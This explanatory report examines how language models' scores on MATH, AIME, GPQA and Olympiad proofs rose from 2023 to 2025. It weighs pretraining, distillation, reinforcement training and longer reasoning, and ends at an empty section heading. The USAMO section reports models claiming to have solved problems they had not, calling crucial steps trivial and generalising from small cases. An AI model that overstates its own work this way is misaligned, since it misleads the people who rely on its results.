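# Reasoning-model progress from 2023 to 2025: how much came from imitative pretraining and how much from reinforcement training

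## How scores rose from 2023 to 2025 and how reasoning models are trained

A large language model is a neural network that learns from text by predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). In 2023 the best models failed most problems from the harder school mathematics competitions and most graduate-level science questions. By the end of 2025 they got nearly all of them right. Developers made several changes during this period, at roughly the same time. They put more mathematics and code into the training text, trained models to imitate large numbers of synthetic problems and worked solutions, and from September 2024 released reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought (intermediate working) before they answer. Developers train reasoning models partly with reinforcement learning, in which a model makes its own attempts at a problem and an automatic check rewards the ones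 that succeed. Researchers disagree about how much of the rise in scores came from imitating text and how much from reinforcement. In *Lecture 5* of a course on the later stages of training, Nathan Lambert still treats it as an open question whether reinforcement gives a model new abilities or draws out what it has already learned from text.

### Three tests and their scores

Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, collected 12,500 problems from American high-school competitions, 7,500 for training and 5,000 for testing, in seven subjects and at five levels of difficulty. One of the easier problems asks how many different pairs of marbles Tom can choose from one red, one green, one blue and three identical yellow marbles (the answer is seven). The model writes a solution and puts its final answer in a marked box. A program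 then compares that answer with the reference answer, ignoring harmless differences such as 0.5 against 1/2. The model gets no credit for its working, and guessing scores close to zero because the answers are free-form. Six university students tried 20 of the problems, with an hour and no calculator. One who dislikes mathematics solved 8, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad solved 18. The language models of 2021 scored between 3.0% and 6.9%. Hendrycks and colleagues calculated that, if the trend at the time continued, a model would need about 10^35 parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) to reach 40%.

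The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is for students who do well in the first round of the US competitions. It has 15 questions and lasts three hours. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a random guess has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right. According to OpenAI, a score of 13.9 out of 15 would place a student among the top 500 in the country. New exams appear every year, so researchers can test models on questions that did not exist when training ended. The drawback is that each exam is short, so one question is worth 6.7 percentage points.

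GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A) consists of 448 questions in biology, physics and chemistry, each with four options, so random guessing would score about 25%. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that experts who held or were working toward a PhD in the field scored 65%, or 74% excluding questions the experts later recognised as flawed. It also reports that skilled people from other fields scored 34%, after spending more than half an hour on average with free use of the web. Most published scores are for GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* explains that the expert validators answered these questions correctly, while at most one in three non-experts did. Because the questions were selected partly on the original experts' correct answers, those experts' scores are not a fair human baseline for the subset. OpenAI recruited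 other PhDs, who scored just under 70%, according to a news report reproduced in Human Progress' *In awe scientists impressed by latest ChatGPT model o1*.

The MATH scores in the table come from OpenAI's *simple-evals*, the company's public evaluation code. The AIME scores come from OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which announced its first reasoning model, o1, and from *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025). Except in the last row, the GPQA Diamond scores come from runs by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Epoch AI could not obtain GPQA Diamond scores for the March 2023 release of GPT-4, so the first row uses the June 2023 update. All figures are percentages for a single attempt, without tools such as a Python interpreter.

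| Model | Date | MATH | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 (June update) | – | – | – | 31 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | November 2023 | 64.3 | – | – | 42 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 76.6 | 9.3 | – | 49 |
| o1 | September 2024 (full release December) | 96.4 | 74.4 | – | 76–77 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 87.1 | – | – | 69 |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 82.1 | – | 46.4 | 67 |
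| o3 | April 2025 | 97.8 | – | 88.9 | 82 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | – | – | 94.6 | 85 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | November 2025 | – | – | – | 91.7 (Vals AI) |

Small differences in this table mean little. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so the sampling error is about 3.5 points either way for a model that gets half of them right. Scores also vary with prompts and grading. OpenAI reported 60.3% on MATH for GPT-4o in the o1 announcement but 76.6% in its evaluation code. The scores in that code from o1 onward also come from MATH-500, a smaller sample of the same kind of problem. GPT-4o's AIME result is 12% in the text of the announcement and 9.3% in its appendix. Epoch AI compared developers' own GPQA scores with its own runs and found that most agree closely, but o1-preview, an early version of o1, has 73.3% from OpenAI and 50% in Epoch AI's data. These discrepancies are much too small to explain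 a rise from 31 to 85, or from 9 to 74.

By 2026 these tests had largely stopped separating the leading models. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* lists GPT-6 Astra at 96.3%, and Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) describes GPQA and many of the classic mathematics tests as saturated.

### The stages of training

Pretraining comes first and is by far the largest of the text-prediction stages. The model is trained to predict the next token across a very large body of text, including web pages and code. Many developers then add mid-training, which continues next-token prediction on a smaller, selected body of text, often rich in mathematics, code and worked solutions. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Given a question, it may produce an answer or more questions in the same style.

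In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model predicts the tokens of example answers, which teaches it to respond to questions with answers. People wrote most of the early examples, but other models increasingly write them. Training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model is called distillation. Pretraining, mid-training and SFT all train the model to predict tokens, though on different text, so all three count here as imitative learning.

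Reinforcement training usually comes last. Its older form in language models relies on human preferences, with a second model trained to predict what people like scoring each response. Reasoning models made another form prominent, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the final answer. Both forms use the same algorithms. Lambert contrasts a request to explain opportunity cost, which has no definitive answer, with a request for the sum of all primes below 20, where the program only has to look for 77. Programs can also check code by running tests on it.

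Lambert writes that several sources suggest reinforcement training for reasoning became workable only with base models from about 2024 onward. He also reports a finding from the Chinese company Xiaomi's MiMo models that the share of mathematics and code in the pretraining text limits what reinforcement training can achieve. If correct, both observations mean that reinforcement training depends heavily on imitative pretraining, but neither shows that reinforcement training adds little once the base model is good enough.

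### Two objectives

Imitative learning minimises the next-token loss. For a text of $T$ tokens $x_1,\dots,x_T$ and a model with parameters $\theta$,

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}),$$

where $\pi_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$ is the probability that the model gives to the token that in fact came next. A probability of 0.5 costs 0.69 and a probability of 0.9 costs 0.11. Every token in the text contributes, whether it carries the argument or is a comma.

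Reinforcement maximises the expected reward instead:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{q\sim D,\; o\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid q)}\big[\,r(q,o)\,\big].$$

Here $q$ is a question from a set $D$, $o$ is an answer, working included, that the model itself produces, and $r$ is 1 if the check finds the final answer correct and 0 if it does not. The two objectives look further apart than they are. The gradient of $J$, the direction in which training moves the parameters, is

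$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[\,r(q,o)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o\mid q)\,\big].$$

So reinforcement, like imitation, raises the log-probability of text, but the model writes the text itself and the reward determines the size of the increase. Reinforcement therefore can't directly teach a solution the model would almost never write, whereas imitation can train the model on that solution.

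Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, is the best-known way of putting this into practice for reasoning models. For each question the model writes a group of $G$ answers, and the program gives them rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$. Each answer then gets an advantage, which measures how much better it did than the group's mean:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

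Older methods such as Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) train a second network to estimate how well the model should expect to do on a question. GRPO lets the group's mean stand in for that estimate. In the update, token $t$ of answer $i$ contributes

$$m_{i,t}=\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,A_i\big).$$

The contribution of a whole answer with $n_i$ tokens is the average over its tokens, $S_i=(m_{i,1}+\dots+m_{i,n_i})/n_i$, and training maximises

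$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{S_1+\dots+S_G}{G}\right]-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability of token $t$ of answer $i$ under the current parameters divided by its probability when the model wrote it. Training makes every token in an answer more likely if the answer's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. The clip removes the incentive to change a token's probability by much more than a fraction $\epsilon$ from one batch. The last term penalises drift from a reference copy of the model, though Lambert notes that recipes for mathematics usually set its coefficient $\beta$ to zero.

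If all the answers in a group are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. Developers therefore look for problems that the model solves only some of the time, usually in roughly 20% to 80% of attempts, according to Lambert.

### One problem, eight answers

Suppose a developer asks a model eight times for the sum of the primes below 20, the problem used earlier. Two of the answers are 77, which is right. Three are 78, because the model counted 1 as a prime. Two are 75, because it left out 2, and one is 58, because it stopped before 19.

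With more pretraining or mid-training, the model would be trained on other text instead of these eight answers, and some of that text might explain that 1 is not a prime. The mistake would become less likely, and the model would change in many other ways too. This could work even if all eight answers were wrong.

SFT would train the model on a written solution that lists the eight primes, keeps a running total and ends with 77. The model becomes more likely to produce that particular solution, including its wording and layout. If a stronger model wrote the solution and paused to check whether 1 belongs on the list, the trained model also becomes more likely to pause and check, possibly on quite different questions.

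Under GRPO, the two correct answers get a reward of 1 and the six wrong ones get 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. The update makes the working in the two correct answers more probable and the working in the other six less probable. Repeated over many batches, this might raise the success rate from 25% to nearly 100%, even though the training never includes an explanation of why 78 was wrong. The check covers only the final number, so a correct answer reached through two errors that cancelled out would get the same reward. If all eight answers had been wrong, every advantage would have been zero and the update would not have changed the model.

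Increasing inference compute, the computation a model uses while answering, does not change its parameters. With a longer chain of thought, the model might catch the error about 1. Taking a majority vote over the eight answers would not help here, because the wrong answer, 78, wins with three votes. A program that could recognise the right answer would find it among the eight, but such a program often doesn't exist outside tests and training.

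### Counting successes over many attempts

The eight answers contain more information than a single score of 25%. Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ attempts is correct, so pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. To estimate it for one problem, researchers draw $n \ge k$ answers, count the $c$ correct ones and compute

$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

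The fraction is the share of all possible selections of $k$ answers that contain no correct one. With $n=8$ and $c=2$, pass@1 is $1-6/8$, or 25%. For pass@4, there are 70 ways to pick four answers out of eight, and 15 of them miss both correct ones, which gives $1-15/70$, or 79%. Researchers prefer this formula to plugging the observed 25% into $1-(1-0.25)^4$, which gives 68%, because the simpler method's estimates are too low on average. They then average the estimates over all problems in the test.

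Comparing pass@k before and after reinforcement training helps show what the training changed. If pass@1 rises but pass@k at large $k$ hardly moves, the model has become more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally, which researchers call sharpening. If pass@k at large $k$ also rises, the model can solve problems it consistently failed before, which counts as expansion. The distinction is less clear than these terms suggest. A model with a pass@1 of 1% on a problem has a pass@256 of 92%, and raising its pass@1 to 90% makes it much more useful, whether the change is called sharpening or expansion.

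Random guessing also raises pass@$k$ as $k$ grows. On a four-option test such as GPQA, it reaches a pass@8 of 90%, so results at large $k$ are almost useless for measuring a model's ability. On AIME, the same problem starts at around a thousand attempts, where random guessing would reach 63%.

### Four candidate causes

The first possible source of the rise in scores is the pretraining text, including the text used in mid-training. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* says that code and mathematics in the training data help the model develop robust reasoning skills. There was evidence of this in 2021, years before reasoning models. Hendrycks and colleagues assembled an extra set of mathematical exercises, and pretraining on it brought a 0.1-billion-parameter model roughly level with a fine-tuned model 130 times its size, though both scored very low.

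That same body of text shows that the causes are hard to separate. Computer scripts generated about 5 million of its exercises, so it was also an early case of the second candidate, synthetic problems and solutions. Since then, other language models have usually written these. If such a model went through reinforcement training, a student model that learns to copy its solutions benefits from that training without having had any itself. Anyone who considers only the student's own training will then attribute the whole gain to imitation.

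The remaining possible explanations for the higher scores are reinforcement training and inference compute. The two tend to rise together because reinforcement training leads reasoning models to write longer chains of thought. Vals AI recorded about 1,700 tokens per question on GPQA Diamond for GPT-4o, 5,000 for o1 and 8,200 for GPT-5. OpenAI reported that o1's AIME accuracy rose smoothly with more reinforcement training and with more inference compute. OpenAI (2025) says it raised both training compute and inference-time reasoning by a further factor of ten for o3, so an outsider cannot tell from the scores how much each contributed.

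Extra computation does not help every model much, though. Hendrycks and colleagues found in 2021 that having a model write out a solution before its answer made it less accurate. When OpenAI chose answers by a vote over 64 attempts, GPT-4o gained only four points on AIME 2024, from 9.3% to 13.4%, and o1 gained nine, from 74.4% to 83.3%. Voting is a crude way to use computation, so this result is weak evidence about what longer thinking would have done for GPT-4o. Still, how much a model benefits from thinking time seems to depend on how it was trained to use that time.

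### The level of ability and the jump between models

People who disagree over which cause mattered most are often answering different questions. Some are explaining where a finished model such as o3 gets its ability, while others are explaining why it scores higher than an earlier model. Pretraining can account for nearly all of the ability but only a small part of the improvement. A model with random parameters would never write a correct AIME solution, so reinforcement would have nothing to reward, and in that sense all of a finished model's ability depends on imitation. But pretraining cannot explain any difference between two models built from the same base model.

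The causes also amplify each other's effects, so there may be no unique way to divide the credit. Suppose, with invented figures, that a weak base model scores 2% and a strong one 20%, and that the same reinforcement run raises them to 5% and 80%. The total gain from the weak base model to the strong reinforced one is 78 points. Someone who counts the pretraining improvement first will credit pretraining with 18 of those points and reinforcement with 60. Someone who counts reinforcement first will credit it with 3 and pretraining with 75.

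How much of the improvement seems to come from reinforcement training depends on which two models one compares. GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model, and o3 came out within days of each other in April 2025. GPT-4.1 scored 46.4% on AIME 2025, and o3 scored 88.9%. That gap seems to come from reinforcement training and longer thinking, although OpenAI has not said that the two share a base model. On GPQA Diamond, GPT-5 scored 54 points higher than the GPT-4 of June 2023, and GPT-4.1 had already gained 36 of those points. Better pretraining text could explain much of that earlier gain, but so could solutions copied from reasoning models, which existed by the time GPT-4.1 was released.

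Between GPT-4o and o1, OpenAI's scores on GPQA Diamond rose from 59.5% to 92.8% in physics and from 40.2% to 64.7% in chemistry, but only from 61.6% to 69.2% in biology. This is roughly what we would expect if the new training had improved multi-step calculation more than it added knowledge. However, only about a tenth of the questions are on biology, so getting a couple more right or wrong would noticeably change that score.

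## Exams written after the models were trained

A model can score well on a published exam because it has memorized the answers. Competition problems and their solutions stay online for years, and pretraining covers much of the web, so the training data may include a test problem together with its answer. Researchers call this contamination. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes an example from the Putnam, an American competition for undergraduates. The problem statement lacked a number, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro supplied the right one, 11, presumably from memory. If contamination accounted for most of the rise in scores since 2023, there would be little improvement in reasoning to attribute to either pretraining or reinforcement training.

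Researchers can check whether a model saw exam problems during training by comparing its scores on old problems with its scores on problems that appeared after its training. This comparison depends on evidence that the two sets of problems are equally difficult. Suppose a model gets 80% on an old exam and 60% on a new one. The model had probably seen some of the old problems if human contestants found the two exams equally hard. But if the humans also dropped 20 points, the new exam was harder.

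### New problems for an old arithmetic test

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, made this comparison for GSM8k, a set of about 8,500 school word problems that OpenAI published in 2021. Human annotators wrote 1,205 new problems, named GSM1k, without help from language models. The team matched the new problems to GSM8k in number of solution steps and size of answers. Annotators shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, annotators solved an average of 4.1 old problems and 4.4 new ones, so the new set was if anything slightly easier.

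Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems. The Phi and Mistral families did worse at almost every size, while the scores of the strongest models of mid-2024 barely dropped. Even the affected models could solve arithmetic problems they had never seen. Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems.

Zhang and colleagues also measured the probability that each model assigned to the text of the old test, since models tend to give higher probabilities to text they have trained on. Models that assigned higher probabilities tended to have larger drops. One exception was Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL, which had one of the largest drops but assigned a fairly low probability. Its developers had used a second network to reward its reasoning, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this network passed on information about the correct solutions. If so, information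 about a test can reach a model during reinforcement training as well as pretraining. Developers can also inflate a score without training on any test problem by trying several versions of a model and keeping the one that does best on the test.

### AIME 2024 and AIME 2025

MathArena, a project at ETH Zurich and the Bulgarian institute INSAIT, takes its new problems from annual competitions. Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) say in *MathArena* that they run the available models within hours, or at most a few days, of a competition. Each model answers every question four times, and its score is the average. A program compares the final answers with the official ones, a language model checks the program's verdicts, and a person reviews any disagreement. The team tested more than 50 models on 162 problems from seven 2025 competitions.

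The team checked AIME 2024 for contamination by comparing models' scores on it with their scores on AIME 2025, which was held in February 2025. They used human contestants' results to adjust for difficulty, assuming that a model that matches the top 5% of students in one year should do roughly the same in the next. Many models scored 10 to 20 points higher on AIME 2024 than this rule predicts. QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen family (whose base models probably saw MATH-500 problems too), exceeded the prediction by about 40 points. The discrepancy was much smaller for the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT), which is less well known and so less likely to be in the training data.

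Many AIME 2024 scores are therefore too high, but contamination cannot explain the jump to reasoning models. All the models in this table came out before the two exams took place. The percentages are from Balunovic and colleagues.

| | AIME 2025 | HMMT February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 11.7 | 5.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 25.0 | 13.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70.0 | 41.7 |
| o1 (medium setting) | 81.7 | 48.3 |
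| o3-mini (high setting) | 86.7 | 67.5 |
| Top 1% of human contestants | 84.4 | 66.8 |

o1 led GPT-4o by 65 points on AIME 2024 in OpenAI's figures, and by 70 points on the new exam. The two sets of runs used different settings, so the 5-point difference means little, but o1's lead clearly did not depend on having seen the problems. Even if we took 20 points off o1's AIME 2024 score for contamination and left GPT-4o's unchanged, o1 would still lead by 45.

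New exams can also contain familiar material. The team searched the web and found similar versions of 8 of the 30 AIME 2025 problems, most of them easy. If o1 had answered all eight from memory, it would still have needed to solve about 75% of the other 22 to reach its score.

The later AIME scores are less reliable because the models may have seen the problems in training. OpenAI released GPT-4.1, o3 and GPT-5 after the AIME 2025 exam in February 2025. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a later MathArena report, gives GPT-5.5 a score of 97% on AIME 2026, but OpenAI released that model two months after the exam.

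### From final answers to proofs

AIME and HMMT give marks only for the final answer, which a model can sometimes guess from a pattern without being able to justify it. *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck et al., 2025) tested 11 reasoning models on the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), for which students qualify partly through AIME. Every USAMO problem requires a full proof and is worth seven points, for a total of 42. The team ran the first models within hours of the problems' release, with four attempts at each problem. Four judges, all former national Olympiad team members or finalists in team selection, marked the proofs, with two grading each problem independently.

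The scores were much lower than the AIME scores. o3-mini averaged 0.9 points out of 42 and DeepSeek-R1 averaged 2.0. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google released at about the time of the exam, got 10.3, and a May 2025 update of DeepSeek-R1 got the best result, 12.6. Only one of the 168 solutions from the seven weakest models earned full marks.

Models almost always claimed to have solved the problem. The most common fault was flawed logic. Models also called crucial steps trivial, or checked a few small cases and asserted that the pattern continued. On a problem that required finding every positive integer with a certain property, QwQ worked out that all even numbers have it but then gave only 2 as its boxed answer.

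Petrov and colleagues attribute such mistakes to reinforcement training that rewards a single boxed answer. This is plausible, but the study did not compare QwQ with a version trained without reinforcement, and models can also learn to box their answers from supervised fine-tuning examples. The low scores may also be due to the difficulty of USAMO problems, which are much harder than AIME problems in addition to requiring proofs.

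### Gold-medal scores at the 2025 Olympiad

In July 2025, four months after the USAMO, OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Each company's model solved five of the six problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Neither model was available to the public.

OpenAI's Alexander Wei said in a statement, reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison, that the model worked in two 4.5-hour sessions without tools or the internet. Three former IMO medallists graded each solution. Wei credited general-purpose reinforcement learning and the use of more computation while the model was answering. OpenAI did not share technical details, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems*. In Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?*, members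 of the team said that late in the project they had extended the model's thinking time to hours, with surprisingly large gains.

Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, report that IMO coordinators gave Google DeepMind's model 35 out of 42 points. The model could explore several solutions in parallel and combine them before answering. Google had given it further reinforcement training with new techniques, using data on multi-step reasoning and theorem proving. Google also gave it access to a curated collection of good solutions to other problems and included general hints on IMO problems in its instructions. The organisers confirmed that the solutions were complete and correct, but they did not examine the system that produced them.

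The problems were new, so neither model could have remembered the solutions. When Balunovic and colleagues gave the same six problems to public models, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.3 points and GPT-5 scored 16, three short of a bronze medal. Those scores already relied on extra computation, because each model wrote 32 proofs per problem and chose the best. Google's gold-medal system scored about 22 points more than Gemini 2.5 Pro. It had more reinforcement training, used inference compute differently, and was given a collection of solutions, but it is hard to tell which of these changes mattered. Luong and Lockhart do not explain whether the system trained on the solutions, which would be imitation, or consulted them while it worked.

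Public models soon caught up. MathArena entered models for the December 2025 Putnam, and official graders marked their proofs. *Beyond Benchmarks* reports that DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, running in software designed to help it write proofs, scored 86%, enough to place among the top three human contestants. GPT-5.4 reached 95% on USAMO 2026, whereas no model released before USAMO 2025 had reached 5% on that exam. The weakness in proofs was therefore temporary, not a fixed limit of models trained by reinforcement on final answers.

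### Why GPQA is harder to interpret

GPQA does not have a new edition every year, so researchers cannot repeat the AIME comparison. It instead uses questions whose answers are hard to look up, and its Diamond subset keeps only those that most skilled people from other fields got wrong even with web access. This is good evidence that an outsider can't find the answers with half an hour of searching. But a model could still have trained on the questions, which have been public since November 2023. It could also benefit from the specialist literature in its pretraining text, which it may be able to use far better than any outsider with a search engine.

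A higher GPQA score could therefore mean that a model knows more chemistry, that it is better at working through a calculation, or that it has seen the question before. From the New World's *GPQA is not a reasoning benchmark* argues that the test measures information retrieval, which is probably too strong a claim. o1's largest gain over GPT-4o was in physics, and *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (2025) reports a similar pattern for reasoning models in general, whose results in chemistry and biology still lagged. Longer reasoning should not have helped so much in physics if the questions only required retrieving facts, and we would expect models that had memorised the whole test to do about equally well in all three subjects.

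Reasoning models also wrote their longest answers to the chemistry questions, so longer reasoning alone did not make up for their weakness there. They may have lacked the necessary knowledge, but the questions may also require kinds of reasoning that models do poorly, such as working out the three-dimensional structure of a molecule.

### Near copies and the source of the skill

A new exam rules out recall of the exact problems, but a model may still have been trained on problems that differ only in wording. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched for such near copies in the training data of Olmo 3, which is public. They found at least one for 76% of the problems in a test drawn from the programming site CodeForces, and for every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises. Developers usually filter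 out test problems by looking for matching text, but the best single filter removed only 6.5% of the near copies.

The team then trained Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the problems in MuSR, a test of reasoning about short stories. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on both that half and the half the model had not seen. When near copies made up only 4 in 10,000 training examples, the team's estimate of the natural rate, scores on unseen problems still rose by 10 to 11 points. The gains mostly did not carry over to related tests, but the comparison for MuSR is weak because Olmo 3 was close to guessing on the related test.

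This matters for AIME 2025 because a new AIME resembles the unseen half of an old test. Practice on earlier AIME problems could raise a model's score without making the model better at mathematics in general. Spiesberger and colleagues did not test competition mathematics, so the size of any such effect on AIME is unknown. The gains on HMMT and on Olympiad proofs suggest that the models learned more than the AIME format, but those competitions use many of the same techniques. Students also prepare for them with old problems, and few people would say that a student who does well on a new exam after such practice lacks mathematical ability.

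New exams are even less informative about which stage of training produced the skill. DeepSeek-R1, which had extensive reinforcement training, scored 70% on AIME 2025. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B, a smaller model that was trained to imitate R1's solutions and had no reinforcement training afterward, scored 60%. Both models came out before the exam, so neither could have been trained on the answers.

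## From GPT-4o to o1: estimates made from outside the laboratories

OpenAI could measure what each stage of o1's training added by testing the model before and after that stage. Outsiders have had to estimate this from test scores, token counts and a few published charts.

### o1's gain in units of pretraining

More pretraining compute reliably raises test scores. Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI used this relationship to put a size on the jump to o1, by asking how much more pretraining compute GPT-4o would have needed to match it. They call the answer the compute-equivalent gain. To calculate it, they first collected the training compute and scores of models from one family, such as OpenAI's GPT series, and fitted an S-shaped curve (a sigmoid). In its simplest form such a curve is

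$$s(C)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(a+b\log_{10} C)}},$$

where $s$ is the share of questions answered correctly, $C$ is the pretraining compute, and the fit determines $a$ and $b$. They then found the compute $C^*$ at which the curve reaches the reasoning model's score, and divided it by the compute $C_0$ of the model without reasoning training:

$$\text{compute-equivalent gain}=\frac{C^*}{C_0}, \qquad s(C^*)=s_{\text{reasoning}}.$$

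In an invented example, suppose that ten times more pretraining compute triples a model's odds of answering correctly. An older model gets 50% (odds of 1 to 1) and its reasoning counterpart gets 75% (odds of 3 to 1). The gain is then equivalent to ten times more pretraining compute. If ten times more compute multiplied the odds by only 1.73, the same two scores would give a gain of 100 times. The result is therefore very sensitive to the slope of the fitted curve.

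Epoch AI estimated a gain of about 9x for o1 on GPQA Diamond, although it thinks o1 probably took less than 20% more training compute than GPT-4o. It repeated the calculation for other pairs of models and for two mathematics tests, MATH level 5 (the hardest problems in MATH) and OTIS Mock AIME (a practice AIME exam). Most estimates fell between 1x and 100x, with a central value of about 10x.

Epoch AI calls these estimates highly uncertain. Few models have both a known score and a usable compute estimate, and some scores may reflect contamination. The pairing of models is also partly guesswork. OpenAI may have built o3 on GPT-4.1, for example, in which case some of o3's gain over GPT-4o came from better pretraining rather than reasoning training. The estimates are probably also too low. Later GPT models had better training methods as well as more compute, but the curve is fitted as if compute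 explained all of their improvement. It therefore overstates the effect of compute and understates how much more of it GPT-4o would have needed to match o1.

GPT-4.5 provides a rough check. It was not a reasoning model, and Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably used more compute to train it than to train o1. More pretraining, along with whatever else OpenAI had improved by February 2025, raised its GPQA Diamond score about three-quarters of the way from GPT-4o's to o1's. A high score on this science benchmark therefore depends less on reasoning training than o1's announcement might suggest, although reasoning training achieves it with much less compute.

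### Splitting the gain between training and longer answers

The compute-equivalent gain reflects every difference between the two models, including how long they think. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet makes it possible to partly separate the effect of training from that of longer thinking, because users can turn its long chain of thought ("extended thinking") on or off. Epoch AI compared it with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, assuming that the newer model was the older one plus reasoning training. About half of the gain, on a logarithmic scale, appeared with extended thinking off, and the rest came from turning it on. A tenfold gain would therefore be about 3.2x from training multiplied by about 3.2x from longer thinking.

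This overstates the gain from training because, as Epoch AI acknowledges, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet even with extended thinking off. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, avoids this problem by comparing the models at equal answer length. He plotted Epoch AI's scores against the average number of output tokens, with tokens on a logarithmic axis. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results at different thinking budgets lie close to a straight line, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's result lies slightly below it. The vertical distance from that result to the line is the gain at equal length. The rest of the gain comes from answers up to about 30 times as long.

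The table gives Ord's results in percentage points.

| Test | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

Scores can't go below 0% or above 100%, so the straight line cannot continue forever, and the older model's score on the mock AIME was already close to 0%. Ord says that an S-shaped curve would make the split on that test less extreme, but that longer reasoning would still account for most of the gain.

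This comparison assumes that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the starting point for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic described the newer model, with extended thinking off, as an upgraded version of the older one. The upgrade could have come from reinforcement alone, or also from more pretraining or new fine-tuning examples. Ord argues that any such extra improvement would only strengthen the conclusion, because the gain at equal length would include it and reinforcement would account for even less than 6, 9 or 4 points. The largest of the three gains is on GPQA Diamond, which depends most on specialist knowledge. This would fit some additional training on text, though the differences are too small to establish it.

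Ord's argument is right about the gain at equal length, but a better base model might also make long answers more productive. Part of the 28 points on MATH level 5 would then come from pretraining rather than thinking time. The assumption could also fail in the opposite direction if Anthropic had already given Claude 3.5 Sonnet some reinforcement training on checkable problems, because the comparison would leave out that training's contribution.

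Epoch AI describes o1's reasoning training as both fine-tuning on examples of reasoning and reinforcement learning, and Anthropic may have used a similar mixture. The gain at equal length includes the effects of both, so we cannot use it to determine how much came from imitation.

### Who gets the credit for length

Ord is mainly interested in costs and so counts longer reasoning separately. A developer pays for training once, but a model that writes 30 times as many tokens costs about 30 times as much to run each time it does so. Ord estimates that reinforcement raised the total training cost of the first reasoning models by only about 1%, so nearly all the expense of their higher scores came from use.

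The split is harder to defend as an explanation of why scores rose, because it lacks a measurement of what Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have scored if it had also written answers 30 times as long. Let $x$ be the number of points it would have gained on MATH level 5 from the extra length. The total gain between the two models is 34 points, so reasoning training adds 6 points when answers are short and $34-x$ when they are long. If $x$ is 28, training adds 6 points at either length. If $x$ is zero, the older model would have gained nothing from longer answers, and all 34 points would have depended on the training.

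The true value is probably much closer to zero than to 28. Ord agrees that reinforcement unlocked the ability to use long chains of thought productively. GPT-4o's small gain from voting on AIME also suggests that a model without this training gets little from extra computation, although voting over many answers differs from making one long attempt. So most of the "longer reasoning" column looks like a joint effect of training and inference compute, and attributing it to inference alone understates the contribution of training.

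Reinforcement may not have been the only way to produce that effect. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B learned to write long solutions just by copying R1's, and came within ten points of R1 on AIME 2025. A developer with a reasoning model to copy can therefore teach another model to use length productively through imitation, but OpenAI had no such model to copy when it built the first one.

### The two o1 charts

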